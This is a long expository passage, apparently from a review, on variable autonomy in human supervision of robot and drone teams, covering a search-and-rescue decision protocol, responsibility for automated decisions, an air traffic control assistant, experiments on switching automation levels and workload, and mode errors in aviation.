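The 20-second limit follows from the earlier estimate that the operator needs 30 seconds to understand the situation and choose. An operator who accepts at second 20 can decide by second 50, which leaves 10 seconds to repeat the route and set off. Accepting later probably leaves too little time for a considered choice.

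The best-case exchange begins at second 0, when drone 3 sends its request: the ridge is shorter but windy, the valley is longer and crosses drone 4's sector, and the drone will take the valley if it gets no answer. The operator finishes with drone 1 at second 15, opens the request and accepts it at second 18. Once the drone acknowledges this, the operator holds the decision. At second 48 the operator sends "ridge". The drone repeats "ridge" and leaves at second 50. After passing the gorge, it reports that it is choosing its own path again, so the operator doesn't have to remember to hand control back.

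In the earlier timeline, the operator sent the drone over the ridge at second 58. The operator had spent 10 seconds choosing a level of automation, setting it and checking that the change had worked. The rules save those 10 seconds because accepting the request does all three.

If the operator refuses at second 18, perhaps because drone 1 is in worse trouble, drone 3 makes the decision itself at once and sets off for the valley. A refusal is more useful than no reply because it shows that the operator has seen the request and lets the drone act before the time limit runs out.

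If no answer comes by second 20, the drone takes over the decision, announces that it will take the valley route, warns drone 4, and leaves at second 30. During those 10 seconds the operator can still stop it, but only by naming a route, because taking the decision back without naming one would restart the discussion with too little time to finish it. An operator who already knows about the jacket can name the ridge without comparing the routes. If the operator accepts the decision at second 18 but hasn't chosen a route by second 50, the decision goes back to the drone, so a distracted operator can't leave it hovering until the battery fails.

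Because of radio delay, an acceptance that the operator sends just before second 20 may reach the drone just after it. The operator would then believe they held a decision that the drone had already taken over. An acceptance should therefore take effect only when the drone acknowledges it, and the operator's display should show "sent" until then.

The operator can also change the rules beforehand. Once the ranger reports the jacket, a single command could make the ridge the route that drone 3 takes if nobody answers. Giving that command while the operator isn't busy would help more than having a perfect protocol at the gorge.

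### When two drones ask at once

Suppose drone 1 loses its camera picture two seconds before drone 3 stops. Drone 1 can circle safely for three minutes, and the operator needs 45 seconds to fix the camera. If the operator takes requests in order of arrival, drone 3 gets no answer and leaves for the valley at second 30, while the operator works on a camera that could have waited. Taking the request with the earliest deadline first gives drone 3 its route by about second 33 and still leaves drone 1 more than two minutes of safe circling.

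If both drones must leave within 60 seconds, the operator can't use their deadlines to choose between them. Finding each drone takes three seconds and each decision takes 30, so the operator would finish the second decision at second 66. One drone will have to act alone, and it should be the one whose own choice would do less harm. The operator can compare those choices quickly because each request states what the drone will do if nobody answers. Drone 1 would return to base, which is harmless, but drone 3 would mistakenly take the valley, so the operator accepts drone 3's request and refuses drone 1's. Neither drone wastes time waiting.

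Two drones that act alone can also get in each other's way. If the same cloud blocks drones 3 and 4, each might enter the other's sector at the same time. Order of arrival works well here because it hardly matters which drone gets the airspace, as long as only one does. The drones can reserve airspace through a directory like the one van Diggelen and colleagues use for choosing a leader, and the second to ask has to pick another path.

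### When operator and drone disagree

The operator wants to send drone 3 to the ridge, but the drone's software ranks the ridge below the valley because of the wind. Klein and colleagues list goal negotiation among their ten challenges, since a machine that can't represent or change its goals will get in the way when the plan must be revised. If the negotiation starts at second 48, though, the drone has little time left to fly to either place.

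The drone should therefore raise its objection in the first message. If the request already describes the wind over the ridge, an operator who chooses the ridge has taken the warning into account, so the drone should object again only if something has changed, such as a stronger gust.

A drone should refuse an order outright only when it physically cannot carry it out. If the wind is too strong for it to fly across the ridge, it must report that immediately. The designers should set the wind limit before the flight and show it to the operator. Otherwise, overly cautious software could refuse orders that the drone is able to carry out. A drone that expects only a slower or bumpier flight should go where the operator sends it.

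The operator could also give a reason, such as "Jacket found on ridge", which takes a few seconds to type. If the drone's software can use the reason, the drone may stop proposing the valley. Otherwise typing it only wastes time, so the operator needs to know whether the software can use reasons.

### Who answers for the outcome?

Suppose nobody answers, drone 3 takes the valley, and the walker is lying beside the ridge path. The record shows that a request appeared on the operator's screen, that it went unanswered for 30 seconds, and that the drone followed its rules. The operator had the authority to choose the ridge and did not use it, but was dealing with drone 1 that whole time.

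Philosophers have debated similar cases involving self-driving cars and military robots. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that drivers of automated cars have no special duty to step in, because accidents would be so rare that it would be unfair to expect people to stay alert enough to prevent them. They propose that users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly take the blame for what some autonomous weapons do, because the programmers can't predict it, the commander's orders don't fully determine it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. John Danaher added that people who are harmed want someone to punish, and an insurance payment may not satisfy them.

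Nyholm thinks these worries wrongly assume that the machine acts alone. A self-driving car pursues a goal and follows rules, but its passenger chose the destination, lawmakers and designers set the rules, and someone can stop it or change its software. He compares it to a child raking leaves under a parent's instruction and supervision. The child does most of the work, but the two are acting together, and the parent is in charge. If an adult supervises a child who robs a bank on the adult's initiative, we blame the adult. A person who chooses to run a dangerous machine that behaves at random is still responsible for the harm it causes.

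So some human is responsible for drone 3's flight, but which one? Google and Tesla answered this kind of question differently after two crashes in 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, the company accepted some of the responsibility. After the driver of a Tesla in "autopilot" mode died in a collision with a truck, Tesla maintained that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm proposes asking who is supervising the machine, who can start, take over or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands broadly how it works. He also counts ownership and official roles, but doesn't offer a formula.

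Responsibility for drone 3's route could fall on several parties. The supervising operator could override the drone by naming a route before second 30. Whoever programmed the route ranking made the drone prefer the valley, and whoever approved the rule set let it take the valley if the operator didn't answer. The rescue service assigned one person to supervise four drones, which made an unanswered request likely sooner or later.

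Nyholm's account is weakest when the operator has very little time to act. He holds the person in a Tesla-like case responsible because that person is supervising the driving and would take over if necessary. An operator who is busy with another drone is nominally supervising, but could not have taken over. His argument from collaboration shows convincingly that responsibility doesn't vanish, but it gives no reason to put most of it on the person who happened to be at the controls. His own questions about who could observe and stop the machine suggest that much of it should move to the people who designed the arrangement.

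A fair test of responsibility is whether the operator could have done what the rules required. They needed a warning they could notice, enough information and time to choose, and a working control. An operator who accepted the request, had 30 seconds and picked a bad route for no good reason should be held responsible, but not one who had five seconds between two other emergencies, regardless of the authority the rules gave them. The waiver for an operator who is flying another drone by hand states this in advance, so nobody has to argue after an accident about whether the operator's silence was negligent.

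The law may assign liability differently. In many countries an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence, and a manufacturer for a defective product, even if neither was in control at the moment of the accident. A switch of control at second 20 therefore doesn't necessarily transfer liability, although it may be important evidence of who was at fault.

### Designing with responsibility in mind

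Research on changing levels of automation has paid little attention to responsibility. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers from 2010 to 2021 on robots whose autonomy varies during operation. Search and rescue was the most common application, with 13 papers. The reviewers found few studies, if any, that dealt with responsibility, and none that considered anyone affected by the robot other than the operator.

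Seven of the 11 guidelines concern research and design: choose a set of ethical principles, decide what the robot is for, identify everyone it affects, assess the ethical risks, study representative people, plan studies with their input, and evaluate more than performance. In a search, the people affected include the walker, the walker's family, the rangers on the ground and anyone under the flight path. They might well disagree with the operator about whether a drone should ever choose the valley by itself.

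The other four guidelines concern the robot. The first is to let the context determine who can start a switch, since operator-set, system-set and shared switching trade human control against efficiency and consistency. The second is to let autonomy vary by function instead of only between "manual" and "automatic". The third is to decide when changes are fixed. Designers can assign a level to each part of a task before it starts, which suits regulated or dangerous work but can't adapt to surprises. They can also leave all changes to be decided during the task, but an operator may then be unprepared when the robot hands control back, or may take control when they aren't fit to use it. Reinmund and colleagues favour fixing some assignments in advance and leaving others open. The rule set for drone 3 does this by fixing the time limits but letting the operator change the drone's default route.

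The last guideline concerns what triggers a switch. A system that estimates workload from an operator's heartbeat or eye movements collects personal data, and cameras on a rescue drone may record people in distress.

They are also exploring a recorder for robots, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store sensor readings, actions and the robot's internal state for accident investigators. For a robot that changes levels, the recorder would also need to store who was in charge of each decision and when that changed. To judge drone 3's operator fairly, investigators would also need to know what was on the operator's screen and what the operator had to do for the other three drones at the time, because a log that shows only "request sent, no answer" makes the operator look careless.

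### Final authority for the human, limited authority for the machine

The strongest reason to give people the final decision is that a machine can't be held responsible for what it does. According to Nyholm, a self-driving car can pursue goals and follow rules under supervision, but it can't understand criticism of its actions or defend them with reasons. People also get information that the software doesn't. A clear chain of command also makes it easier to find out afterwards who decided what.

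Final authority is of little use, though, to an operator who has no time to exercise it, and a machine that usually chooses correctly can prevent more accidents by acting than by warning. The case for machine authority is strongest when the action is narrow, known in advance and reversible. Flying down a valley meets those conditions fairly well, since the operator can call the drone back and lose only some battery charge. Deliberately crashing the drone to avoid a helicopter does not meet them, and a designer would have to justify that power by showing that there was no alternative.

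The two positions are closer than they look. When a drone acts on a default that the operator approved before take-off, a human has still made the decision, only earlier and with less information. The disagreement is over how far that approval extends. It covers a blocked gorge, which anyone planning the search could foresee, but it hardly extends to finding the walker's jacket beside one of the two ways round, because the operator didn't have that situation in mind when approving the default that morning.

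### Explicit rules in air traffic control

A recent design shows how professionals want such rules to work. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a digital assistant for controllers who manage aircraft between airports. CODA handles only support tasks, such as transponder code changes, standard arrival routes, routine information for pilots and preparations for handing a flight to the next sector. Keeping aircraft apart always remains the controller's job.

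CODA has three modes, each with its own rule on authority:

| Mode | What CODA may do | What happens if the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitor and inform | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Propose to take over a task | The controller keeps the task, because CODA needs a yes |
| Proactive-Strong | Take over a task after notice | CODA gets the task, unless the controller vetoes it in time |

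In Miller's categories, Proactive-Light resembles approval and Proactive-Strong resembles override. The system sets the mode, using three measures: traffic, the load of routine tasks, and an estimate of the controller's mental state from body signals and behaviour. Each measure has a current and a predicted level, which count as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high:

score = (weight₁ × current level) + (weight₂ × predicted level), where the weights add up to 1

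The highest of the three scores determines the mode. For example, if the weights are equal, traffic is medium now, and CODA predicts high traffic, the score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If the thresholds were 2.2 for Proactive-Light and 2.8 for Proactive-Strong, CODA would move from Manual to Proactive-Light. To keep the mode from switching back and forth rapidly, the thresholds for moving back down are lower, and a score has to stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time.

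CODA may enter Proactive-Strong only with a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, and it leaves that mode if the estimate becomes unreliable. This rule is cautious about giving CODA authority, but if a sensor fails during a traffic peak, tasks that CODA was taking over by itself start to need the controller's approval when the controller has the least time to give it.

CODA can be allowed to work on a task in one situation but not in another. It may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but a speed change that keeps two aircraft apart is the controller's responsibility. If two aircraft may be in conflict, CODA can't take over any task for either of them. When CODA proposes or takes a task, the display is meant to show what has changed, which flight it affects, why now, what will happen if the controller does nothing, and what the controller can do about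 it.

The researchers developed these rules in three workshops with eight experienced controllers, all instructors, and a few students. The first version gave controllers five seconds to veto a takeover. The two controllers at the last workshop thought this was much too short, and that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA started it, and to see mode changes about five minutes ahead. By their standard, the 10 seconds that drone 3 allows between announcing the valley and leaving is barely enough, particularly for an operator who may be looking at another drone.

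These are the preferences of a handful of experts looking at a prototype. Veyrié and colleagues present them as design requirements and report no measurements of whether the rules improve performance. CODA's limits also prevent it from making the hardest decision for drone 3, which is whether to fly through drone 4's sector. That route could bring two aircraft close together, so CODA's rules would always leave the choice to the human, even when the human has no time to make it. A designer who applied those limits to the search would have to give drone 3 a different default, such as landing on the ledge.

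## Does switching levels lower the operator's workload?

Raising a drone's level of automation takes some work away from the operator, but someone has to decide that the level should change, make the change, check it, and later reverse it. The operator's workload falls only if the higher level saves more work than these steps add.

The earlier figures for the four search drones show that switching levels can take nearly as much time as it saves. Each drone needs 15 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone. If drone 4 plans its own lanes, it needs only five seconds per visit, so the higher level saves 10. Switching by hand takes the operator about 10 seconds to choose the level, give the command and confirm it, and another five to restore the old level afterwards. The operator has therefore lost five seconds overall after one visit to drone 4, but gained five after the second, a little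 over two minutes after the switch.

Drone 3 hovers for only 60 seconds, during which the operator would visit drone 4 once at most. Raising drone 4's level by hand would therefore free no time before the deadline. If software raised it, the operator would save 10 seconds and spend only a moment reading a notice.

Researchers measure workload by asking operators to rate it, timing them on a second task, or recording body signals such as heart rate. These measures can disagree. For example, an operator may feel less busy but respond more slowly.

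### Switchable levels against fixed ones

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that used a simple version of the Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In the game, one person leads a team of robots against another team of the same size. People commanded up to eight robots by calling automated plays, setting waypoints by hand, or both.

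In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when people could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, but they rated their workload slightly higher.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. People did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when they supervised four robots, but not when they supervised eight. Perhaps people with eight robots had no attention left for choosing between methods, although the result would look the same if they had stopped using the extra options. A computer model that repeatedly simulated the operator's tasks produced workload differences close to those people reported, so the differences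 probably come from the work each interface requires.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested software that decided when to help the operator, whereas RoboFlag operators made that decision themselves. In each of its two experiments, 16 young adults supervised one simulated drone and one ground robot in five-minute missions. They had six seconds to identify each target the drone found. They also had to restart or re-route the ground robot when it stopped, answer radio calls, and press a key whenever a symbol moved on the map.

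The researchers ran the first experiment without automation to set the difficulty. People noticed only 35% of the moving symbols while they were working on the drone's targets, and 13% while the ground robot's status bar was flashing to show that the robot needed help. In the second experiment, if a person had noticed fewer than two of the first four moves by halfway through a mission, the software took over identifying the drone's targets for the rest of it.

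| Measure | No aid | Aid for everyone from halfway | Aid from halfway if the person had missed too many moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |
| Symbol moves noticed after halfway | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly after halfway | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |

The differences in workload and in noticing moves were all statistically significant. The two kinds of aid did not differ significantly on the questions about the situation. People with the triggered aid also answered more radio calls and answered them faster, so they seem to have used the time they saved on targets for their other tasks.

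Almost everyone fell below the threshold that triggered the aid, so it came on in 60 of the 64 missions with the triggered aid, including every mission the 16 people ran at the higher difficulty. In those 60 missions, people got the same help at the same moment as in the condition where everyone received it. Before halfway, the conditions did not differ in how many moves people noticed. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the triggered aid's advantage to its sensitivity to each person's needs, but something other than well-timed help must account for most of that advantage, and the experiment does not identify what.

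The comparison with no aid is more convincing. The aid took over a task with up to 20 short deadlines per mission, and operators didn't have to turn it on. Operators still had to follow what it found so they could recommend a route for a platoon at the end. But no condition had the aid on from the start, so the experiment can't show whether switching it on halfway is better than leaving it on throughout.

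*Adaptive Automation for Human Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers used an aid that worked out the best descent path for each aircraft. The controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was available all the time. Workload may have been lower because the controllers had less advice to read, which is itself work.

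*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes a longer series of experiments that the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran with a simulation of several drones. In one experiment, the software changed the level of automation for image analysis according to how well the operator was doing on five types of task. Compared with a fixed level, this improved performance on image analysis and other tasks, and participants felt that it reduced their workload.

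The software raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people spent much of their time at high levels, where operators are more likely to stop checking. The researchers then made the software lower the level more readily than it raised it. People spent more time at lower levels and were still faster and more accurate with the images than people at a constant level, which suggests that switching can help without keeping automation as high as possible.

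In 2006 Sellner and colleagues compared four ways of controlling a team of robots that assembled a structure together: the robots working alone, a person controlling them remotely, and two forms of "sliding autonomy". In the first form, the person helped when the system requested it, and in the second, the person could also step in without a request. Goodrich and colleagues note that the study found strong trade-offs between how long the job took, how well the robots did it, and how much work the operator had. A team that is short of time could therefore reasonably choose a different arrangement from one whose operator is overworked.

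### Should the operator or the system set the level?

In 2012, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared automatic and operator-set switching in the Air Force simulation. In some trials, the system changed the image-analysis level according to performance. In others, the same participants could change it whenever they liked by clicking in a window. When participants controlled the level, their workload was higher, but they noticed more changes elsewhere on the display and felt more confident about their decisions.

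The differences in performance were small. Ruff and Calhoun report that change detection was slightly better with operator-set switching and image analysis was slightly slower. They suggest that choosing levels may keep people alert to the unexpected. If so, some of the extra workload is useful. An operator who has been adjusting the search drones might notice sooner that drone 3 has stopped. In the earlier timeline, noticing took 15 seconds, longer than choosing a level and setting it.

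Personality also influenced which level people chose. Highly extraverted participants tended to pick the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants tended to pick a level that required their consent. If a rescue service left the choice entirely to its operators, drone 3 could fly on during one shift and hover during the next when nobody answers it.

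Gloria Calhoun later argued that operators should switch the levels themselves, in the article *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022). The Air Force work supports part of her case, because the operator keeps authority over the automation and stays involved. But setting levels takes time, so her argument depends heavily on an interface that makes this quick.

Ruff and Calhoun describe one attempt, called FLEX-IT. An operator can fly a drone by hand with stick and throttle, call a play by voice, or use a method in between. One in-between method turns stick movements into a bendable line on the map, which the drone follows. Setting a path this way typically took less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that it would save about 90% of the attention needed to fly the same path by hand. That is a large saving on a long flight, but drone 3 has only a minute before it must leave. Nineteen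 drone operators rated the general idea as promising. Pilots and video-game players who later tried a version for several drones wanted it to be easier to use and more flexible.

Having a choice doesn't always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information the automation gave about itself. These participants used the automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting. The choice concerned explanations rather than control, but like switching levels, it took effort.

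### Two hundred searchers, one supervisor

Kidwell and colleagues did not test shared switching. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared it with operator-set and system-set switching in a simulated wilderness search. Each participant supervised 200 robotic searchers and had 10 minutes to find five missing people. Ten items from a backpack lay around each missing person, and hundreds of irrelevant objects were scattered across the map. Everything the searchers found went into a queue, and the participant had to keep or reject each object.

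The searchers had three levels of responsibility. At the high level, they chose their own areas and swept them 30 metres apart. At the medium level, they combed a small area around a backpack item, 6 metres apart, until someone was found there. At the low level, they swept an area the supervisor assigned, then stopped and waited.

With system-set switching, the supervisor only classified items. Whenever the supervisor recognized something from a backpack, some of the searchers dropped to the medium level and searched the area around the item. With operator-set switching, the supervisor assigned searchers to areas and made every level change. With shared switching, the supervisor and the system could both change levels, and a searcher that finished its assigned area chose the next one itself.

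Twelve people took part in the first experiment, with either 200 or 400 irrelevant objects on the map. Neither the number of objects nor the type of switching significantly affected how many missing people they found. Having 400 objects instead of 200 increased the time that items waited for a decision, from 926 to 1,726 simulation time steps with operator-set switching and from 511 to 2,059 with shared switching. Items therefore waited less time with shared switching when there were 200 objects and more time when there were 400, but this reversal was not statistically significant.

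In the second experiment, with 18 participants, the researchers kept the load high, slowed the searchers, and halved their chance of spotting an object. This made the supervisor's judgment more important. Some participants also had a map of likely areas, one of which was wrong.

| Measure | Searchers set the level | Supervisor sets the level | Both can set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps to classify an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |
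| Time searchers sat idle | None | 18% | None |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Most (tied) | Most (tied) |

Supervisors classified items fastest when the searchers set the level, because classifying was then their only task. But the searchers had no information about where to concentrate, so they covered nearly the whole map, where 400 of the 455 items were irrelevant, and found the fewest missing people.

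This is weaker evidence against system-set switching than it looks, because supervisors in that condition lost the ability to direct searchers as well as to change levels. They might have found more people if the system had changed levels but still let them point searchers to promising areas.

The comparison between operator-set and shared switching is fairer, because the supervisor could direct the searchers in both. Results for missing people were the same, but with shared switching supervisors classified items 40% faster and spent significantly less time managing the searchers. With operator-set switching, searchers stood idle when the supervisor was too busy to direct them, had not noticed that they had finished, or could not find them on the screen, whereas with shared switching they kept working. This is the best evidence among these experiments that changing who sets the level can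 lower workload without harming the result.

Under shared switching, supervisors often overrode a searcher's choice of area and sent it a long way when others were closer, which wasted travel time. The map of likely areas made little difference to most results, and Hardin and Goodrich suspect that such poor assignments cancelled out some of the map's value.

Workload also differed greatly between the two experiments under the same arrangement. With high load and shared switching, an item waited 2,059 time steps in the first experiment and 550 in the second, probably because the second experiment's slower searchers with weaker sensors sent fewer items to the queue at a time. If so, how fast the robots produce questions can matter more than who switches their level of automation.

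### Automatic behaviour in a game of tag

Goodrich and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on what happens while the operator is away. Eleven people each guided three simulated robots that had to tag three opponents in a maze. To tag an opponent, two robots had to be close to it at the same time. At random moments a game of Tetris took over the screen, and the operator could not see or control the robots until it ended.

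The participants tried five arrangements:

1. They drove the robots by hand.
2. They could also order a robot to wander or to follow an opponent.
3. Robots could also start wandering or following by themselves, and free themselves when stuck.
4. The operator could also move the whole team with one command, but the robots stopped when they arrived.
5. The robots went back to choosing their own behaviour after a team move.

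Robots spent the most time near an opponent under the third and fifth arrangements, less under the second and fourth, and least under manual control. The third did better than the fifth while the operator was attending to the robots, but worse during Tetris. Under the fifth, people used more of their attention for planning, and their plans kept working while they played Tetris.

The researchers did not ask for workload ratings in this experiment, so it shows how automation shifted the operator's work but not whether it reduced the total. The experiment also added new behaviours along with new ways of switching, so their effects are hard to separate. The fourth arrangement offered a team command that the third lacked, but few people used it. When people did use it, the robots did badly during Tetris because they stood still after each move until the operator returned, so the command saved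 little work.

For the search, this favours having each drone return to its own lanes after carrying out an order. An operator who sends drone 4 around an obstacle could then turn to drone 3 without having to remember to restart drone 4 on the other side.

### What should trigger a system-set switch?

The Air Force experiments found that performance improved when the software adjusted the level to the operator's performance. Any change of level might have helped, though, by breaking the monotony. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this possibility with 24 people in two groups. The level depended on performance in one group and on elapsed time in the other, where it changed about as often as it had in an earlier performance-based study.

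Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few people, a useful difference could have gone undetected. The level of automation also changed significantly more often in the performance-based group. The researchers recommended a "yoked" design for the next test, in which each person whose performance triggers changes has a partner who gets the same changes at the same times. The partners would differ only in whether the help matched their own needs. Until someone runs such a test, any advantage of performance triggers over a simple timer remains unproven in this simulation.

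Performance triggers are also slow. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo estimate that performance measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change. Drone 3 could be over the valley before its operator's performance had dropped measurably. Measuring performance may also require an extra task, which adds to the workload the system is supposed to reduce. Body signals respond faster, but as of 2007 nobody had shown that they work reliably in rough field conditions.

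In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell had people perform a simulated drone task while a neural network estimated their workload from body signals. Help given when the network detected high workload improved performance more than help given at random times, and it worked best when the threshold was set for each person. Because the study included help at random times, it is better evidence that timing matters than the 2009 experiment, in which almost everyone got help at the same moment.

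SAHRTA, which Heard, Fortune and Adams described in 2020, uses a more detailed estimate that separates workload into cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech components. It predicts how the operator's performance will change, then adjusts either the level of automation or the way the system communicates. The right adjustment depends on the kind of overload. If the operator is listening to a ranger on the radio, a spoken alert makes the overload worse, but a message on the screen may work. If the operator is watching drone 1's camera, a spoken alert may be the better choice.

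SAHRTA improved overall performance in an expanded version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which one person does several cockpit-like tasks at once. The battery tests multitasking reasonably well, but it doesn't require the person to remember what several robots are doing.

There is still little recent evidence on whether switching levels lowers the operator's workload. The designers of CODA, the air traffic assistant, have published no measurements of its effect on workload. In the 2026 trial by Jiang and colleagues, alerts lowered workload, but they concerned a single robot, so they reduced needless interruptions rather than reassigning work across a team.

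Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies from several industries and estimated that adaptive automation lowers workload by about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average operator to roughly the 31st percentile of workload in the comparison group. The reductions were largest when the operator's state triggered the switch, and smallest and least consistent when performance triggered it. Johnson also cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which performance triggers sometimes made people feel more loaded, tired and anxious.

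The estimate is weak evidence about switching itself, though, because it combines operator-set with system-set switching and compares them with both fixed automation and manual work. Any automation that removes a task will compare well with manual work, even if its level never changes. The paper also doesn't list the 35 studies, so readers can't separate the two comparisons.

The search drones could use a simpler trigger that needs no sensor. When the operator accepts drone 3's request, which will occupy the operator for about 30 seconds, software could let drones 1, 2 and 4 plan their own lanes. It could restore their old levels once the operator sends a route. Hardin and Goodrich used a similar trigger, with searchers changing level when the supervisor recognized a backpack item. The operator would do no extra work to make the switch, but would need to know about the arrangement beforehand.

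### Why the results differ

Whether a higher level of automation lowers workload depends largely on whether it removes the task. In the 2009 experiment, software took over a job that people had been doing against a six-second limit. In one of the Air Force experiments, people took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because the software made mistakes and checking its routes took more time than the automation saved. An operator who doesn't trust drone 4's lanes would have the same problem.

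The automation level of one task can also affect performance on another. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which participants assigned new jobs to drones and then re-routed the drones to do them. Participants finished both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. Raising the level of a single task may therefore slow the next one, and a system that fine-tunes many levels separately could lose much of what it gains elsewhere.

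The effort of operator-set switching depends on the interface and on practice. Assigning 200 searchers through menus takes much more effort than one click in a window. Most participants had only brief training, and with more, the supervisors who sent distant searchers might have learned to use closer ones. In the 2009 experiment, however, the aid had much the same effects when people repeated each condition, so a little practice did not make it redundant.

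It also matters whether robots can make progress while they wait. Hardin and Goodrich list this as one of three requirements for shared switching, along with people and robots having complementary abilities and the operator being able to direct many robots efficiently. A few waiting robots hardly slow a search by 200, but drone 3 is a quarter of its team and makes no progress while it hovers. Shared switching therefore needs a time limit for drone 3, though it suits the other three drones, which can keep searching whatever the operator is doing.

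Finally, the experiments whose numbers appear here had only 11 to 24 participants, nearly all of them in simulations that lasted minutes. A real search can last for hours, and then the few seconds it takes to set a level matter less and boredom matters more. Cummings and Mitchell's four fixed levels performed alike in quiet sessions and differed only when events came close together, so an average over a long, quiet search could easily hide a minute when a switch helped or hindered the operator.

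## Does switching make the robots harder to predict?

If software raises the levels of drones 1, 2 and 4 while the operator deals with drone 3, the operator gains time for the gorge. But three drones that were flying assigned lanes a moment ago are now planning their own. Predictability is how well one party can foresee what another will do next, and switching levels can reduce it in three ways:

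- The operator may not foresee what a drone will do at its present level, such as which slope drone 4 will search next.
- The operator may not foresee when a drone's level will change.
- The drones may not foresee when the operator will step in. Drone 4 may clear its sector because drone 3 has announced the valley route, only for the operator to send drone 3 over the ridge.

An operator can fail to predict a drone's route, its changes in automation level, or both. A drone whose level never changes can still pick a surprising route, and a drone can change level without warning and then fly as it would have without the change.

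### The trade-off between workload and unpredictability

In 2007 Chris Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued that a team of people and machines has to trade off competence, the operator's workload and the unpredictability of the automation. Competence means how often the whole team does the right thing, and in how many situations. A competent search requires many decisions. The operator can reduce workload by leaving more of them to the drones, but is then less sure what the drones will do. Settling for less competence can reduce both workload and unpredictability. For example, drone 3 could always land when its route is blocked, which is easy to predict and takes the operator no effort, but then nobody searches beyond the gorge.

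The same trade-off applies to the decision to change a level. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, automatic switching makes the system less predictable, while manual switching adds to the operator's workload. They cite a 1994 warning by Billings and Woods that users may be unable to predict a truly adaptive system, which could then increase the workload it was meant to reduce. Bradshaw has also remarked that adaptivity reduces predictability.

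The search drones show how this works under each type of switching:

| Who changes drone 4's level | Operator's work | What the operator may not foresee | What drone 4 may not foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | About 15 seconds to raise the level and later restore it | Which lanes the drone will choose | When the operator will change its level |
| System | A moment to read a notice | When the level will change, and which lanes the drone will choose | When the operator will give it a new order |
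| Either | Between the two | Whether the software has changed the level since the operator last set it | Whether the operator will reverse a change |

Kidwell and colleagues' results fit this pattern because their participants reported both more work and more confidence when they set the level of automation themselves. Hardin and Goodrich found that shared switching reduced work without harming the search, but they did not measure how often the robots surprised their supervisors.

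The trade-off is weaker than the table suggests, because some automatic switches are easy to predict. For example, if accepting drone 3's request also raises the other drones' levels of automation, the software makes the switch, but the operator's click triggers it. If the operator's heart rate triggered it instead, the switch might happen at the same moment, but the operator could not predict it. Predictability may therefore depend more on whether the operator can observe the trigger than on whether the operator or the software makes the switch.

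### Mode errors and automation surprises

Most of what researchers know about losing track of automation comes from aviation. A mode error occurs when someone takes an action that would suit one level of automation while the machine is at another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a cockpit in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle on the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees, and only a separate mode indication showed which the aircraft would follow. Drone 3's map could cause the same mistake. If a click on the ridge is an order at one level but only marks a point of interest at another, an operator could click, turn to drone 1, and leave drone 3 hovering.

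With simpler machines, a person who had lost track of the mode did no harm until they pressed something. Modern automation can carry out long sequences without any input, so an operator can also go wrong by doing nothing. It can also change mode as a side effect of a command. In one airliner, selecting a lower altitude activated a different descent mode if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. This contributed to a crash in which the pilot apparently did not realise that the aircraft was so close to the old target, and so had no reason to expect a mode change. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, with the engines at idle, too late to recover.

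Sarter and Woods call such events automation surprises. To study these surprises, they had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with events chosen to test how well the pilots understood the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65% of the pilots did not know that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

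Later, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of several ways to do this, and 14 thought at least one wrong method would work. When the radio signal that guides the descent failed, about half did not know how the automation would respond. Only five knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, was available.

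Some pilots could correctly describe the throttle settings afterwards but had not used this knowledge during the take-off. So more training in how the modes work might not be enough unless people also practise using that knowledge under pressure.

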